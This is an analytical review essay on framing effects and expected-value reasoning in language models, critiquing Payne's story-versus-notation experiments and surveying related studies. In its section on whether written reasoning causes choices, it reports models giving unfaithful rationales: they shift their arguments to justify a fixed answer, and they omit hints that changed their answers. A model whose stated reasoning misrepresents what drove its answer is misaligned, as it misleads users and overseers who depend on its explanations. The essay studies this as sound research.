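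A small change to the numbers would make the calculation matter. Suppose a model can have 0.5 points for certain or take a gamble:

| Gamble | Expected value | Option with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 1.0 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | Neither |
| 50% chance of 1.4 | 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 | The gamble, in both frames |

A risk-neutral model that calculates correctly would always take the gamble on 1.4, so its framing gap would be zero. A model that takes this gamble only in the loss frame gives up 0.2 expected points each time it plays safe in the gain frame. If it had written down the expected values, 0.7 and 0.5, right before playing safe, its choice would be much better evidence that the frame can outweigh the calculation.

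Ties in expected value also make a weak influence look strong. Suppose a model scores each option as its expected value minus k times its variance, where k measures risk aversion. The certain option scores 0.5 and the gamble on 1.0 scores 0.5 − 0.25k. If k is 0.01 in the gain frame and −0.01 in the loss frame, the model always takes the certain option in the gain frame and always gambles in the loss frame. This tiny change in k produces the largest possible framing gap. The gamble on 1.4 scores 0.7 − 0.49k, which is more than 0.5 as long as k is below about 0.41, so the model would choose that gamble in both frames.

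An experimenter could measure the strength of the frame by raising the prize until the model switches to the gamble. If it switched at 1.1 in the loss frame and 1.5 in the gain frame, for example, the gamble's expected value at the switch would be 0.55 and 0.75 respectively, so the frame's effect would be 0.2 points. Payne's design can detect a much weaker effect than this, but it can't distinguish a weak effect from a strong one.

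### When calculation settles the choice

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested models on decisions where the expected values did differ. A model had to answer a multiple-choice question or decline. It gained points for a correct answer, lost points for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If a correct answer earns r points, a wrong one costs c, and the model has probability p of being right, it should answer when

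pr − (1 − p)c > 0, which means p > c / (r + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 8, a model should answer only if it is at least 8/9, or about 89%, sure. Wu and colleagues show two replies to this problem, both from a model that put its confidence at 95%. In one reply, the model calculated 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 and concluded that it should answer. In the other, it skipped the calculation and wrote that the potential loss outweighed the potential gain. Here, unlike in Payne's stories, the model made the right decision only when it did the calculation.

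The models often failed to apply this reasoning when they also had a question to answer. In the most extreme version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could only lose by answering. Yet six models declined only 6% to 42% of graduate-level science questions. When Wu and colleagues removed the question and left only a gamble on four choices, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time.

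Splitting the task into three prompts helped. The model answered the question, estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. It calculated expected values far more often this way. With the penalty of 8, its average score on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31, where 1 means every answer is correct. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt raised the average only to −3.43. Separate prompts also improved the scores of two reasoning models, from −1.41 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and from −1.74 to −0.52 for o3-mini.

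Calculation may not explain all of the improvement, because the separate prompts also generally improved the models' answers and confidence estimates. Wu and colleagues also didn't compare gain and loss wordings. Their results suggest that a model able to use expected value can still fail to do so when the gamble is part of another task. Putting the gamble in a story could have a similar effect.

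### "More" and "less" in arithmetic problems

In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested the effect of wording on problems with a right answer. They wrote 300 problems, each comparing two people's amounts of time, money or something similar. In one example, Person A cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday. Person B also cleans for 8 hours on Monday, but twice as long on Wednesday and half as long on Saturday, so both clean for 28 hours. The model has to say whether Person B's total is less than, more than or equal to Person A's.

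Each problem came in 14 versions. Some had neutral wording, some asked a direct question containing "more", "less" or "equal", and others included a hint such as "Person A often spends more". The extra sentence came before or after the main question. Six models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families first had to reply with a single word.

For each possible answer, Shafiei and colleagues counted how often a model gave it when it was wrong. "Less" was the wrong answer to 181 of the 300 problems, for instance, so a model that gave it to all 181 would have an error rate of 100%. These are the rates for two of the models when the hint came at the end:

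| Model | Wrong answer given | Neutral wording | "Less" hint | "More" hint | "Equal" hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Less | 27% | 98% | 4% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | More | 69% | 0.5% | 96% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Less | 12% | 20% | 46% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | More | 46% | 58% | 25% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Equal | 34% | 9% | 13% | 76% |

GPT-4o-mini mostly repeated the word in the hint. Claude often did the opposite when the hint was "more", wrongly answering "less" almost four times as often as with neutral wording. This may be because the hint is about Person A and the answer is about Person B, and if Person A often spends more, Person B presumably spends less. Both models therefore seem to have given the hint more weight than the numbers, although Claude responded to its meaning rather than its wording. The "equal" hint avoids this complication because it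 implies the same answer for either person, and it more than doubled Claude's rate of wrong "equal" answers.

Working step by step reduced the errors considerably. When the models could reason freely before answering, most of the error rates fell below 30%, although the hints still had some influence. A fixed format with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer worked less well. Shafiei and colleagues read some of these replies and found that the models had often done the arithmetic correctly but then phrased the result using the word from the hint. For example, a model might correctly write that Person A spends less than Person B when the expected answer was that Person B spends more.

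Writing out the working can therefore weaken an effect of wording, at least when the model reaches an answer that way. The models tested date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer of these errors even without writing out their working.

### Calculating correctly and then acting differently

Even when a calculation does recommend an option, a model may not take it. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied this in poker. Suppose the pot holds P chips, a player must pay c to stay in, and she has probability e of winning. Ignoring later bets, paying has an expected value of

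eP − (1 − e)c, which is positive when e > c / (P + c)

Poker players call the right-hand side of the second expression the pot odds. Wang's rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 5 percentage points above them, and otherwise to call, which means paying just enough to stay in. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%, restated the rule correctly and then called instead of raising, explaining that its hand was too marginal for a raise.

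In about 1,900 decisions, Wang found 218 in which Haiku gave plausible numbers and the correct rule but made a decision that contradicted them. All but one of these decisions were more cautious than the rule prescribed. If Haiku had just been bad at comparing two numbers, it should have erred in both directions. In a further run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut such contradictions from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

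Some of these decisions may have been sensible poker, since Wang describes the rule as simplified and a good player wouldn't raise with every hand that passes its threshold. Still, Haiku had the rule and the numbers but let a verbal judgement of the hand sway it. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, did this much less often. Such contradictions made up 8% of its classifiable errors, compared with a third of Haiku's.

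The models nearly always carried out the decisions they stated. When Haiku had to label its decision explicitly, its action differed from the label only 0.7% of the time. A cruder method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", gave a mismatch rate of 26%, mostly because the model had mentioned several possible actions before settling on one. Experimenters who code rationales automatically could easily mistake these mentions for decisions that the model failed to carry out.

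Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a larger gap in Google's small and medium-sized Gemma 2 models. The models had to choose repeatedly between buttons with unknown average rewards, which requires trying unfamiliar buttons as well as pressing those that have already given rewards. The models' rationales were correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they pressed the button that had done best so far. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples from a simulated maze-like grid in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way.

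*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest parallel with Payne's stories. It tested models on scenes with a choice between protecting an object and protecting a person or animal. In one scene, a healthy dog is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in. The model can move the dog or rescue the device first, and the other stays in the water for another minute. Four human raters chose the object every time in scenes like this. All nine models sometimes chose the person or animal, even though the object then suffered more damage.

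To find out whether the models had misjudged the risks, Li and colleagues asked about each risk separately before asking for a decision. They used eight scenes in which models often put the person or animal first. With extended reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B ranked the risks correctly in all 64 conversations and still chose the person or animal in 37 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its lower reasoning setting, ranked them correctly in 51 conversations and chose the person or animal in only one.

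Li and colleagues don't treat moving the dog first as a moral error, and nobody had told the models to minimise damage. Qwen often justified its choice with a principle, such as putting living beings before property. Similarly, o3 could agree that its military options were worth the same number of points and still object to rewarding an invasion. In both cases the model assessed the outcomes correctly but also applied a value that the assessment left out.

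### Whether the written reasoning causes the choice

The evidence so far concerns what models write and what they choose, but the writing may not cause the choice. Payne asked for the decision and rationale in a single prompt, which he thinks made the rationale "an integral part of the decision". Yet even reasoning that comes before an answer may only justify a choice the model was already going to make. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test for this, in which the experimenter cuts the reasoning short at different points and asks for an answer each time. If the answer stops changing well before the end, the remaining steps probably didn't affect it.

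Another way to test for a causal link is to edit the reasoning. Li and colleagues took unfinished reasoning from four models, added one sentence and let the model continue. After a statement that protecting the person or animal should come before protecting property, the models chose to protect the person or animal 19 to 38 percentage points more often than after a neutral sentence. A reminder that the object faced the greater risk increased choices to protect the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points.

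An added sentence might influence a model unnaturally because it can read like an instruction, so Li and colleagues also replaced statements of this principle that the models had written themselves. In three Qwen models, this reduced choices of the person or animal by 10 to 15 points. Written reasoning can evidently affect a choice, though less than the first experiment might suggest.

The effect of a correct factual conclusion was less consistent. Li and colleagues took conversations in which the model had ranked the risks correctly and removed that ranking from its earlier answers. After the edit, dots3-note-prev chose the side facing the greater harm 82% of the time, down from 97%. Qwen3.5-27B did so 46% of the time, up from 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An experimenter could test Payne's explanation with a similar edit, changing one of the expected values in o3's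 rationale from 0.5 to 0.7 to see whether its choice changed accordingly.

Rationales can also conceal a bias. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Sometimes a model repeatedly gave both questions the same answer and changed its argument to fit. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash said that a river in India isn't south of a salt flat in Argentina because they are in different hemispheres. Asked the reverse, it often said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

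By a fairly strict definition, this happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began, though they acknowledge that the order of the question may have changed which facts a model recalled. The two o3 rationales look similar in that the arguments change while the numbers stay the same. But the frames in Payne's military stories also differ in whose territory is at stake, so changing the argument could be a reasonable response to the facts.

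Models don't always mention what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in their reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. These rates depend partly on the scoring method. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of all cases, while a combination of word searches and three other judges found one in 82.6%.

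Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the models' extended reasoning with their final replies. About 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. Someone who reads only the final reply can therefore miss an influence acknowledged in the reasoning.

Conversely, a model can calculate expected values without writing anything down. Taking half of 1.0 and a quarter of 2.0 is simple enough that it might not need to. So Payne's coders could measure how often models wrote out the expected values, but not how often they calculated them.

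### Numeracy in people

People who are good with numbers tend to be less susceptible to some framing effects. In *Numeracy and Decision Making*, Peters and colleagues (2006) asked people to rate students' work from exam scores given as either the percentage correct or the percentage incorrect. The wording had a larger effect on less numerate people. Subtracting either percentage from 100 gives the other, just as a reader of the disease problem can subtract 400 deaths from 600 people to get 200 survivors. The later experiment by Peters and Levin found a similar difference for risky choices.

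But attention to numbers can also lead people astray. Peters and colleagues asked some people to rate a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise winning nothing. Others rated the same bet, but with a 5-cent loss instead of winning nothing. This lowers the expected value from $1.75 to about $1.71, yet highly numerate people rated the version with the loss as more attractive, while less numerate people did not. Peters and colleagues think that comparing $9 with 5 cents made the prize feel larger.

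## Whether the effect disappears in pure mathematics

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3, two of his five models, the same choice as a formal statement without a story. He ran 400 trials in which the models could call the options equally good and 400 in which they had to pick one. The models gave almost the same answers to the gain and loss versions. He concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories, because the models are "perfect reasoners" when the problem is written in symbols. But switching to notation changed much more than the language.

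### The prompt, line by line

| Line in the prompt | What it means |
|---|---|
| s₀ = 0, or a number below 0 | The starting state: 0 in the gain frame, negative in the loss frame |
| R = 0 | The reference point |
| Δ(ω) = ω − s₀ | If the outcome is ω, Δ is the change from the starting state |
| V(Δ) = Δ | A change is worth exactly its own size |
| A₁: P(Δ = +0.5) = 1 | The first option adds 0.5 for certain |
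| A₂: P(Δ = 0) = 0.5, P(Δ = +1) = 0.5 | The second has an even chance of adding 1 or nothing |
| A₃: P(Δ = 0) = 0.75, P(Δ = +2) = 0.25 | The third has a one-in-four chance of adding 2, and otherwise adds nothing |
| Find a* = arg sup E[V(Δ(a))] | Find the option with the highest expected value |

E[…] means the expected value of the bracketed quantity, and "arg sup" means the option or options with the highest value. The prompt ended with a request for a complete mathematical analysis and the best option. In the free-choice version, a model could declare itself indifferent if several options were best, but in the forced-choice version it had to name one.

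The purely mathematical version keeps the payoffs and probabilities from the stories and adds the value function V(Δ) = Δ. Unlike the curved value function of prospect theory, this one makes a gain of 2 worth twice as much as a gain of 1, and a loss would count as much as a gain of the same size. Anyone who values changes this way and maximises the average value is risk-neutral.

The solution takes three lines:

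E[V | A₁] = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

E[V | A₂] = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

E[V | A₃] = 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

All three options tie for the maximum, so the correct answer is indifference. Neither s₀ nor R appears in the calculation, because the prompt gives the probabilities of the changes. Listing the final states instead would have made no difference, because an option that adds 0.5 ends at s₀ + 0.5, and subtracting s₀ gives 0.5 again. A solver can therefore reach the answer without reading the line that contains the frame.

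The options differ only in variance, which is 0, 0.25 and 0.75 as in the stories, and the objective doesn't mention it.

### What the models answered

| Model | Frame | Declared indifference when allowed to | Took the certain option when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Gain | 100 of 100 | 99 of 99 |
| o3 | Loss | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | Gain | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | Loss | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

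(Each row combines two versions of the problem with 50 runs each. One of o3's forced-choice replies was unusable.)

Payne writes that both models declared indifference every time, but his figures show that GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200 runs. All four exceptions were in the gain frame. This is weak evidence of a framing effect, because four exceptions scattered at random would all land in the same frame about 12% of the time.

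### What the instructions decide

The free-choice result follows from the instructions. The prompt defines value as linear, tells the models to maximise expected value and allows a tie, so indifference is the only correct answer. That answer shows that o3 and GPT-4o could do three short sums and recognise that the totals matched, but not which option they would choose if the prompt didn't specify how to decide.

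Solving one easy problem also does not show that models are "perfect reasoners." *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested 16 recent models (eight pairs, with and without step-by-step reasoning) on discrete probability problems. The models made systematic errors, and their answers depended partly on whether a problem resembled familiar ones or was a reworded equivalent.

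A different value function shows how much the prompt decides. Suppose it measured each final state from R instead of s₀, and used the square-root function from the disease problem. One of o3's rationales gives s₀ as −3, so that number can serve as the loss frame:

| Option | Final state from s₀ = 0 | Value | Final state from s₀ = −3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.5 | 0.71 | −2.5 | −1.58 |
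| A₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | −3 or −2 | −1.57 |
| A₃ | 0 or 2 | 0.35 | −3 or −1 | −1.55 |

A model that solved this version correctly would take the certain option in the gain frame and the riskiest one in the loss frame. This would give it the highest possible framing score, +2, but would show only that it had followed the formula. Similarly, a model that applies V(Δ) = Δ and finds the options tied has not shown that it is free of bias. In one reply, o3 called V a prospect-theory value function and still said it was indifferent. Payne finds this intriguing, but recognising the theory couldn't have changed the answer, since o3 had also noted that the function was linear.

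The notation differs from the stories in several other ways:

| | Stories | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Up to the model | Maximise expected value |
| Attitude to risk | Up to the model | Risk-neutral |
| Calculation | Optional | Required |
| Declaring a tie | Not offered | Allowed in half the runs |
| Frame | A paragraph of context and the wording of every option | The value of s₀ |
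| Harms and benefits beyond the points | Casualties, layoffs, a lost title | None |

Any of these differences could have removed the framing effect, but the goal is probably the most important. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) includes questions such as whether to take a 50% chance of $201, with the instruction "Goal: Maximise expected value". The stated goal gives each question a correct answer. Without it, turning down a slightly favourable gamble would only express a preference.

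Some evidence suggests that a stated goal can change a model's choices even when the story stays the same. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models an even chance of a high or low payoff against a series of certain amounts, to find the amount at which each model switched from the gamble to the certain amount. They then varied the wording of the prompt. In some stories, including one about choosing a crop during a drought, most of the movement in the switching point came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity at stake. In other stories, where a low outcome had a stated consequence such as the closure of a bridge, the switching point barely moved with any change in wording.

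In one of their examples, the prompt doesn't specify a goal. An AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5 calculated that the gamble averaged 45 but turned it down, writing that expected autonomy wasn't "the right thing to optimize". A model could similarly object to points as the goal in Payne's stories, but not in his formal statement, which specified what to optimise.

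To separate the story from the goal, an experimenter would need four conditions, of which Payne ran two:

| | Goal left open | Goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Average framing scores from −0.51 to +1.67 | Not run |
| Notation | Not run | No clear framing effect |

A framing effect that still appeared in a story with a stated goal would be good evidence for his view, but one that appeared in notation without a goal would be evidence against it. Bare gambles come close to notation without a goal, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that conversational models respond to the frame even in those.

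### A loss frame without losses

Another problem is that no option in the loss version makes the starting state worse. That state is below the reference point, but the prompt measures every change from the starting state, and the worst possible change is 0. Each option therefore offers a gain or nothing in both frames, much as the merger story's loss frame offered only degrees of prevention.

Prospect theory therefore doesn't clearly predict a framing effect here. If a chooser treats s₀ as the reference point, the theory predicts the same choice in both frames. It predicts a switch only if the chooser ignores the prompt's definition of Δ and measures outcomes from R. So the absence of a framing effect doesn't show that prospect theory stops applying to models when the scenario wording is removed. A fairer test would include choices involving losses as the prompt defines them, such as a choice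 between a certain change of −0.5 and an even chance of −1 or 0.

### Why the forced choice says more

When a model must choose between options with the same expected value, neither the arithmetic nor the instructions determine which one it should name. Researchers use such ties to study attitudes to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), for instance, includes 10,000 questions about pairs of lotteries with the same expected value but different variances, so a preference for one lottery can't come from a higher average payoff.

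The frame could have influenced the decision in Payne's forced-choice runs, but it had no visible effect. Each model took the certain option in all 100 loss-frame runs. A model that gambled in 3% of runs would have only about a 5% chance of producing that result, so any effect on the models' choices must be very small, at least for this prompt.

Payne describes the preference for certainty as an aversion to variance that the models "smuggled in" themselves. He quotes a reply in which o3 found the tie and then wrote that "a natural tie-breaker is to select the risk-free option". His interpretation is reasonable, but the certain option was also always listed first. Many computer programs return the first item when several tie for the maximum, and a model might do the same.

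The order of options can strongly affect some models' choices. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of written text. In one task, Jev had to choose between removing a small risk completely and reducing total harm by more. It chose the larger reduction 99.6% of the time with the options in one order and 65.6% with the order reversed. Chandramouli and Gernand avoided this order effect by randomising the position of the safe option on every run. Payne could have controlled for it by putting A₃ first in half of his runs.

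Even if the models were responding to certainty and not position, their choices in a tie don't measure the strength of that preference. Mikaelson and colleagues measured switching points, which help estimate it. In one of their tests, the gamble was a 50% chance of 20 tokens, with an expected value of 10, and the certain amounts went up in whole tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all switched at about 9.5 when choosing for themselves. This implies that they gambled when the certain amount was 9 and took certainty when it was 10, where the two options tie.

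Models like these would probably take the certain option in every one of Payne's forced-choice runs, but they wouldn't give up even one token out of ten to get it. GPT-4.1, a close relative of GPT-4o, switched at 7.57 on average, so it would typically prefer 8 certain tokens to a gamble with an expected value of 10. In Payne's test, it would make the same choices as the others. His result therefore doesn't show whether "aversion to variance" means choosing certainty only when expected values are equal or also giving up expected value to get it.

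### How a ceiling can hide a framing effect

When a model takes the certain option every time, we cannot tell whether one frame made that option more attractive than the other. Suppose that a loss frame cuts the odds of choosing the certain option to a third of what they would otherwise be. If a model would otherwise choose it half the time, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3 and the rate drops from 50% to 25%. If a second model would otherwise choose it 99.75% of the time, the odds fall from 399:1 to 133:1 and the rate drops only to about 99.25%. The frame changes the odds by the same factor in both cases, but the second model would still have about a 37% chance of taking the certain option in all 100 runs of each frame.

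Jev is a real example, because Imperatrice and colleagues could see its probabilities as well as its choices. They gave it a well-known framing problem in which a sure option and a gamble have the same expected value. The loss frame raised the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. But Jev always selects the option with the higher probability, which was usually still the sure one, so how often it chose the sure option fell only from 100% to 97%.

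In an adapted version of the problem, Jev took the certain option in all 1,000 runs, so the choices alone showed no framing effect. But the loss frame lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points, whereas prospect theory predicts an increase.

GPT-4o and o3 may still have had no hidden framing effect in the formal condition. They could have been as certain in the loss frame as in the gain frame, especially after writing that choosing the risk-free option was a natural way to break a tie. An experimenter could test this by removing the stated goal and raising the prize until a model gambled in about half of its runs, where a framing effect would be easiest to see.

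### Between the story and the symbols

A bare gamble lies between Payne's two conditions, since it uses ordinary words but has no plot. Mikaelson and colleagues compared bare gambles with stories, although they didn't vary gain and loss wording. They first measured how each model's switching point changed with a gamble's expected value and spread when the prompt gave only the numbers. They then tested 21 settings with more context and checked whether the switching point differed from the one predicted from the numbers alone. Thirteen of these were realistic stories about matters such as medicine, transport or an AI system's computing power. The other eight varied who would receive tokens and what the tokens were for.

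The context changed the switching point in 10 of the settings for GPT-4o and 11 for Claude Sonnet 4, both among Payne's models. Because the certain amount varied, the expected values usually differed, so these changes weren't just different ways of breaking a tie. According to Mikaelson and colleagues, the older models had often worked out the expected values but chose based on the story instead. When GPT-4o chose the option with the lower expected value, it stated an expected value 52% of the time, while most other models did so at least 93% of the time.

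In the newer GPT, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek models, by contrast, the context had a clear effect in at most one setting, the choice of investments for a teachers' pension fund. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, 35% of its replies ignored the story completely, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. The stories stayed the same but their influence largely disappeared, which is at odds with Payne's description of context as "determinative". A story's effect on a choice evidently depends on the model as well as the words. Claude Opus 5, for example, was still more cautious in nine of the 13 stories than its choices between bare gambles would suggest.

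Another experiment suggests that a formula isn't always enough to remove a bias. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, studied a standard business problem in which a seller has to order stock before knowing how much customers will want. If unsold stock is worthless, the most profitable order on average is the quantity q for which

P(demand ≤ q) = (price − cost) / price

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300, the price is 12 and the cost is 3. The right-hand side is 0.75, so the seller should order 225. If the cost is 9, the right-hand side is 0.25 and the best order is 75. People tend to order too few in the first kind of case and too many in the second, as if drawn towards the average demand of 150.

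Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, and giving the models the optimal formula didn't remove the biases. GPT-4's orders were up to 70% further from the optimum than people's, whereas GPT-4o's were close to the optimum. The problem keeps its business setting, so it doesn't test pure notation. But the findings raise the possibility that Payne's formal results depend partly on which models he chose. He didn't test the formal statement on either version of Claude, although they had the largest framing scores in his English stories about the islands and the border.

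### From symbols to language games

Payne argues that the bias must come from the language, because the models choose differently in the gain and loss versions of a story but not in symbols, although the underlying choice is the same. On this account, human language contains human rules of thumb, so a model that works through the decision as a story is already reasoning with those rules.

His experiments support the first two steps, at least for some stories and for two models with one formal prompt. The claim that the underlying choice is the same is more doubtful. The payoffs and probabilities are the same, but the stories add facts that matter and the formal statement adds a goal. Words and numbers can pose different problems even when both are accurate. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025) gives an example in which one lottery pays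 1 for certain and the other pays 5 with probability 0.23 and otherwise 2. Given the numbers, nobody should choose the first, because even the worst result of the second is better. The verbal version describes the first as appealing for its consistency and the second as suited to people who enjoy the excitement of a larger possible gain. A cautious person given only this description could sensibly choose the first.

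Payne's stories keep the exact numbers, so they don't hide information in this way. That makes his comparison better than one between vague words and precise figures, and there is a good case for his interpretation. GPT-4o and o3 chose very differently in the two versions of the championship story, yet neither responded to the frame in the forced-choice notation. In both conditions, the models had to break a three-way tie. They always chose certainty in notation, but in the stories their choice depended on whether they were coaching a team, looking for a job or defending an island. Since the points were the same, the reasons for their choices must have come from something in the stories.

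A small change in framing can also weaken GPT-4o's preference for certainty, even when that preference looks complete. In Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, the loss frame cut its safe choices from 100% to 59%. Unlike Payne's formal loss frame, however, those scenarios mentioned actual losses.

Other experiments show that text can sway a choice without adding any relevant facts. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), models chose repeatedly between three options, each with its own fixed reward, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. Yet meaningful labels on the options could completely determine a model's behaviour.

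Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found something similar with simple gambles and two invented currencies of equal value. They told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that people preferred one of the currencies, then offered a choice between a certain amount and an even chance of 10 units of either currency. The models took the certain amount more often when it was in the favoured currency. The same happened when the reported choices revealed no such preference, such as choosing 12 units of one currency over 11 of the other. But the preference in the first experiment weakened as the models had to give up more to follow it, so the amounts still affected their choices.

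These results make it quite plausible that wording contributed to the framing effects in Payne's stories. They don't establish his final claim, that the reasoning takes place in language. He writes that the narrative of a model's rationale "itself constitutes the reasoning", but his experiments don't test whether changing the rationale would change the choice. In one sense his claim is true of any result, because a language model receives only text and two prompts can differ only in their text. The interesting question is whether a model responds to the associations of a word such as "threat" or to the situation that the words describe.

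Payne bases his account of this on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that the meaning of words depends on the activity in which people use them, which he called a language game. The idea fits the variety in Payne's results, since falling behind in a championship calls for attacking, while losing ground in a career calls for finding a secure job.

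The idea of language games fits the contrast with mathematics less well. Wittgenstein's own examples of language games include solving a problem in practical arithmetic. By his standard, the formal statement starts another game rather than taking a model out of language and into pure reason. The rule of that game is to maximise expected value, and o3 and GPT-4o followed it. The idea also doesn't predict which way a given story will push a model, since Payne could say that career language encourages caution only after he had seen the models being cautious.

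Renaming the three options in the forced-choice prompt would test his view more directly. An experimenter could call them NEGOTIATE, MATCH and ESCALATE, or CONTROL, ATTACK and BLITZ, as in the stories, and keep the notation, the goal, the probabilities and the tie the same. The prompt would still have no score or territory. If the models then stopped choosing the certain option every time, the names alone would have changed their choice.

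## Restating the numbers while keeping the story

Payne took the story away and kept the numbers. The opposite experiment keeps the story and changes only how the prompt states the numbers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, did this with 240 requests for advice about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of her $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. She gives the chance of success and asks what to do. Only the sentence about the chance varies:

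| Version | How the prompt gives the chance, in short |
|---|---|
| Gain frame | "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome" |
| Loss frame | "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive financial outcome" |
| Canonical form | The probability of a positive outcome is 60%, and the probability of no positive outcome is 40% |

Zhang and colleagues later tested the canonical form as a remedy on some of the scenarios. For the main experiment, they wrote each of 240 requests in a gain, a loss and a neutral version, and gave each version four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

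The recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%). Only 42 cases (0.63% of the total) were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". The other 2,111 changes were to or from "uncertain". The loss frame usually moved the advice one step towards "no", changing 1,301 recommendations from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 from "yes" to "uncertain". Every model showed the effect, with rates of change from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The rate for GPT-5 was 33.4%.

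The loss frame also raised the models' risk ratings, by an average of 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success and 0.11 at 80%. Three human raters, who didn't know which frame each reply came from, found a similar difference in 140 pairs of replies. On a five-point scale of how risky a reply made the action sound, they rated the loss-frame replies 3.51 and the gain-frame replies 3.24.

### Why this isn't the disease problem again

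In the disease problem, the loss frame makes people more willing to gamble, but in Zhang and colleagues' study it made models less willing to recommend a gamble. The difference probably comes from what the frame describes. Tversky and Kahneman worded both the certain option and the gamble as losses, whereas Zhang and colleagues reworded only the chance that the risky action succeeds, which is closer to attribute framing. These results show that wording affects models' advice about risks, but they don't reproduce the effect that Payne was looking for.

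A failure to calculate expected value can't explain them either, because the prompts don't contain enough information to calculate one. Suppose the startup would earn the investor a profit of G dollars if it succeeded and lose her whole $8,000 if it failed. Then

EV = 0.6G − 0.4 × 8,000 = 0.6G − 3,200

which is positive when G is more than about $5,333. The prompt gives neither G nor the loss after a failure. The only arithmetic that connects the two frames is 100 − 40 = 60, which all seven models can surely do.

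The story can't explain the difference between the frames, since the friend, the startup and the savings are the same in both. It could still make a model more or less sensitive to the wording. To find out, an experimenter would have to compare the same two sentences with and without a story.

### Replacing the frame or telling the model to ignore it

Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies on 32 of the scenarios, which they had rewritten in a more conversational style. They ran every prompt three times on each of GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One remedy, probability canonicalization, rewrites the prompt to state the chances of both success and failure. The other keeps the framed sentence and adds an instruction to identify both probabilities and base the recommendation on them, however the prompt phrases the outcome.

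| Prompt | Recommendation differed between frames | Average rise in risk rating in the loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction added | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Canonical form | 6.7% | −0.01 |

When a model received the same prompt again, its recommendation differed 7.1% of the time. Canonicalization was almost bound to appear to remove the whole effect, because it turns the gain sentence and the loss sentence into the same sentence, and the rest of the prompt was already the same. Each pair then consists of two identical prompts, so the 6.7% is another measure of how often a model's recommendation changes when the prompt is repeated.

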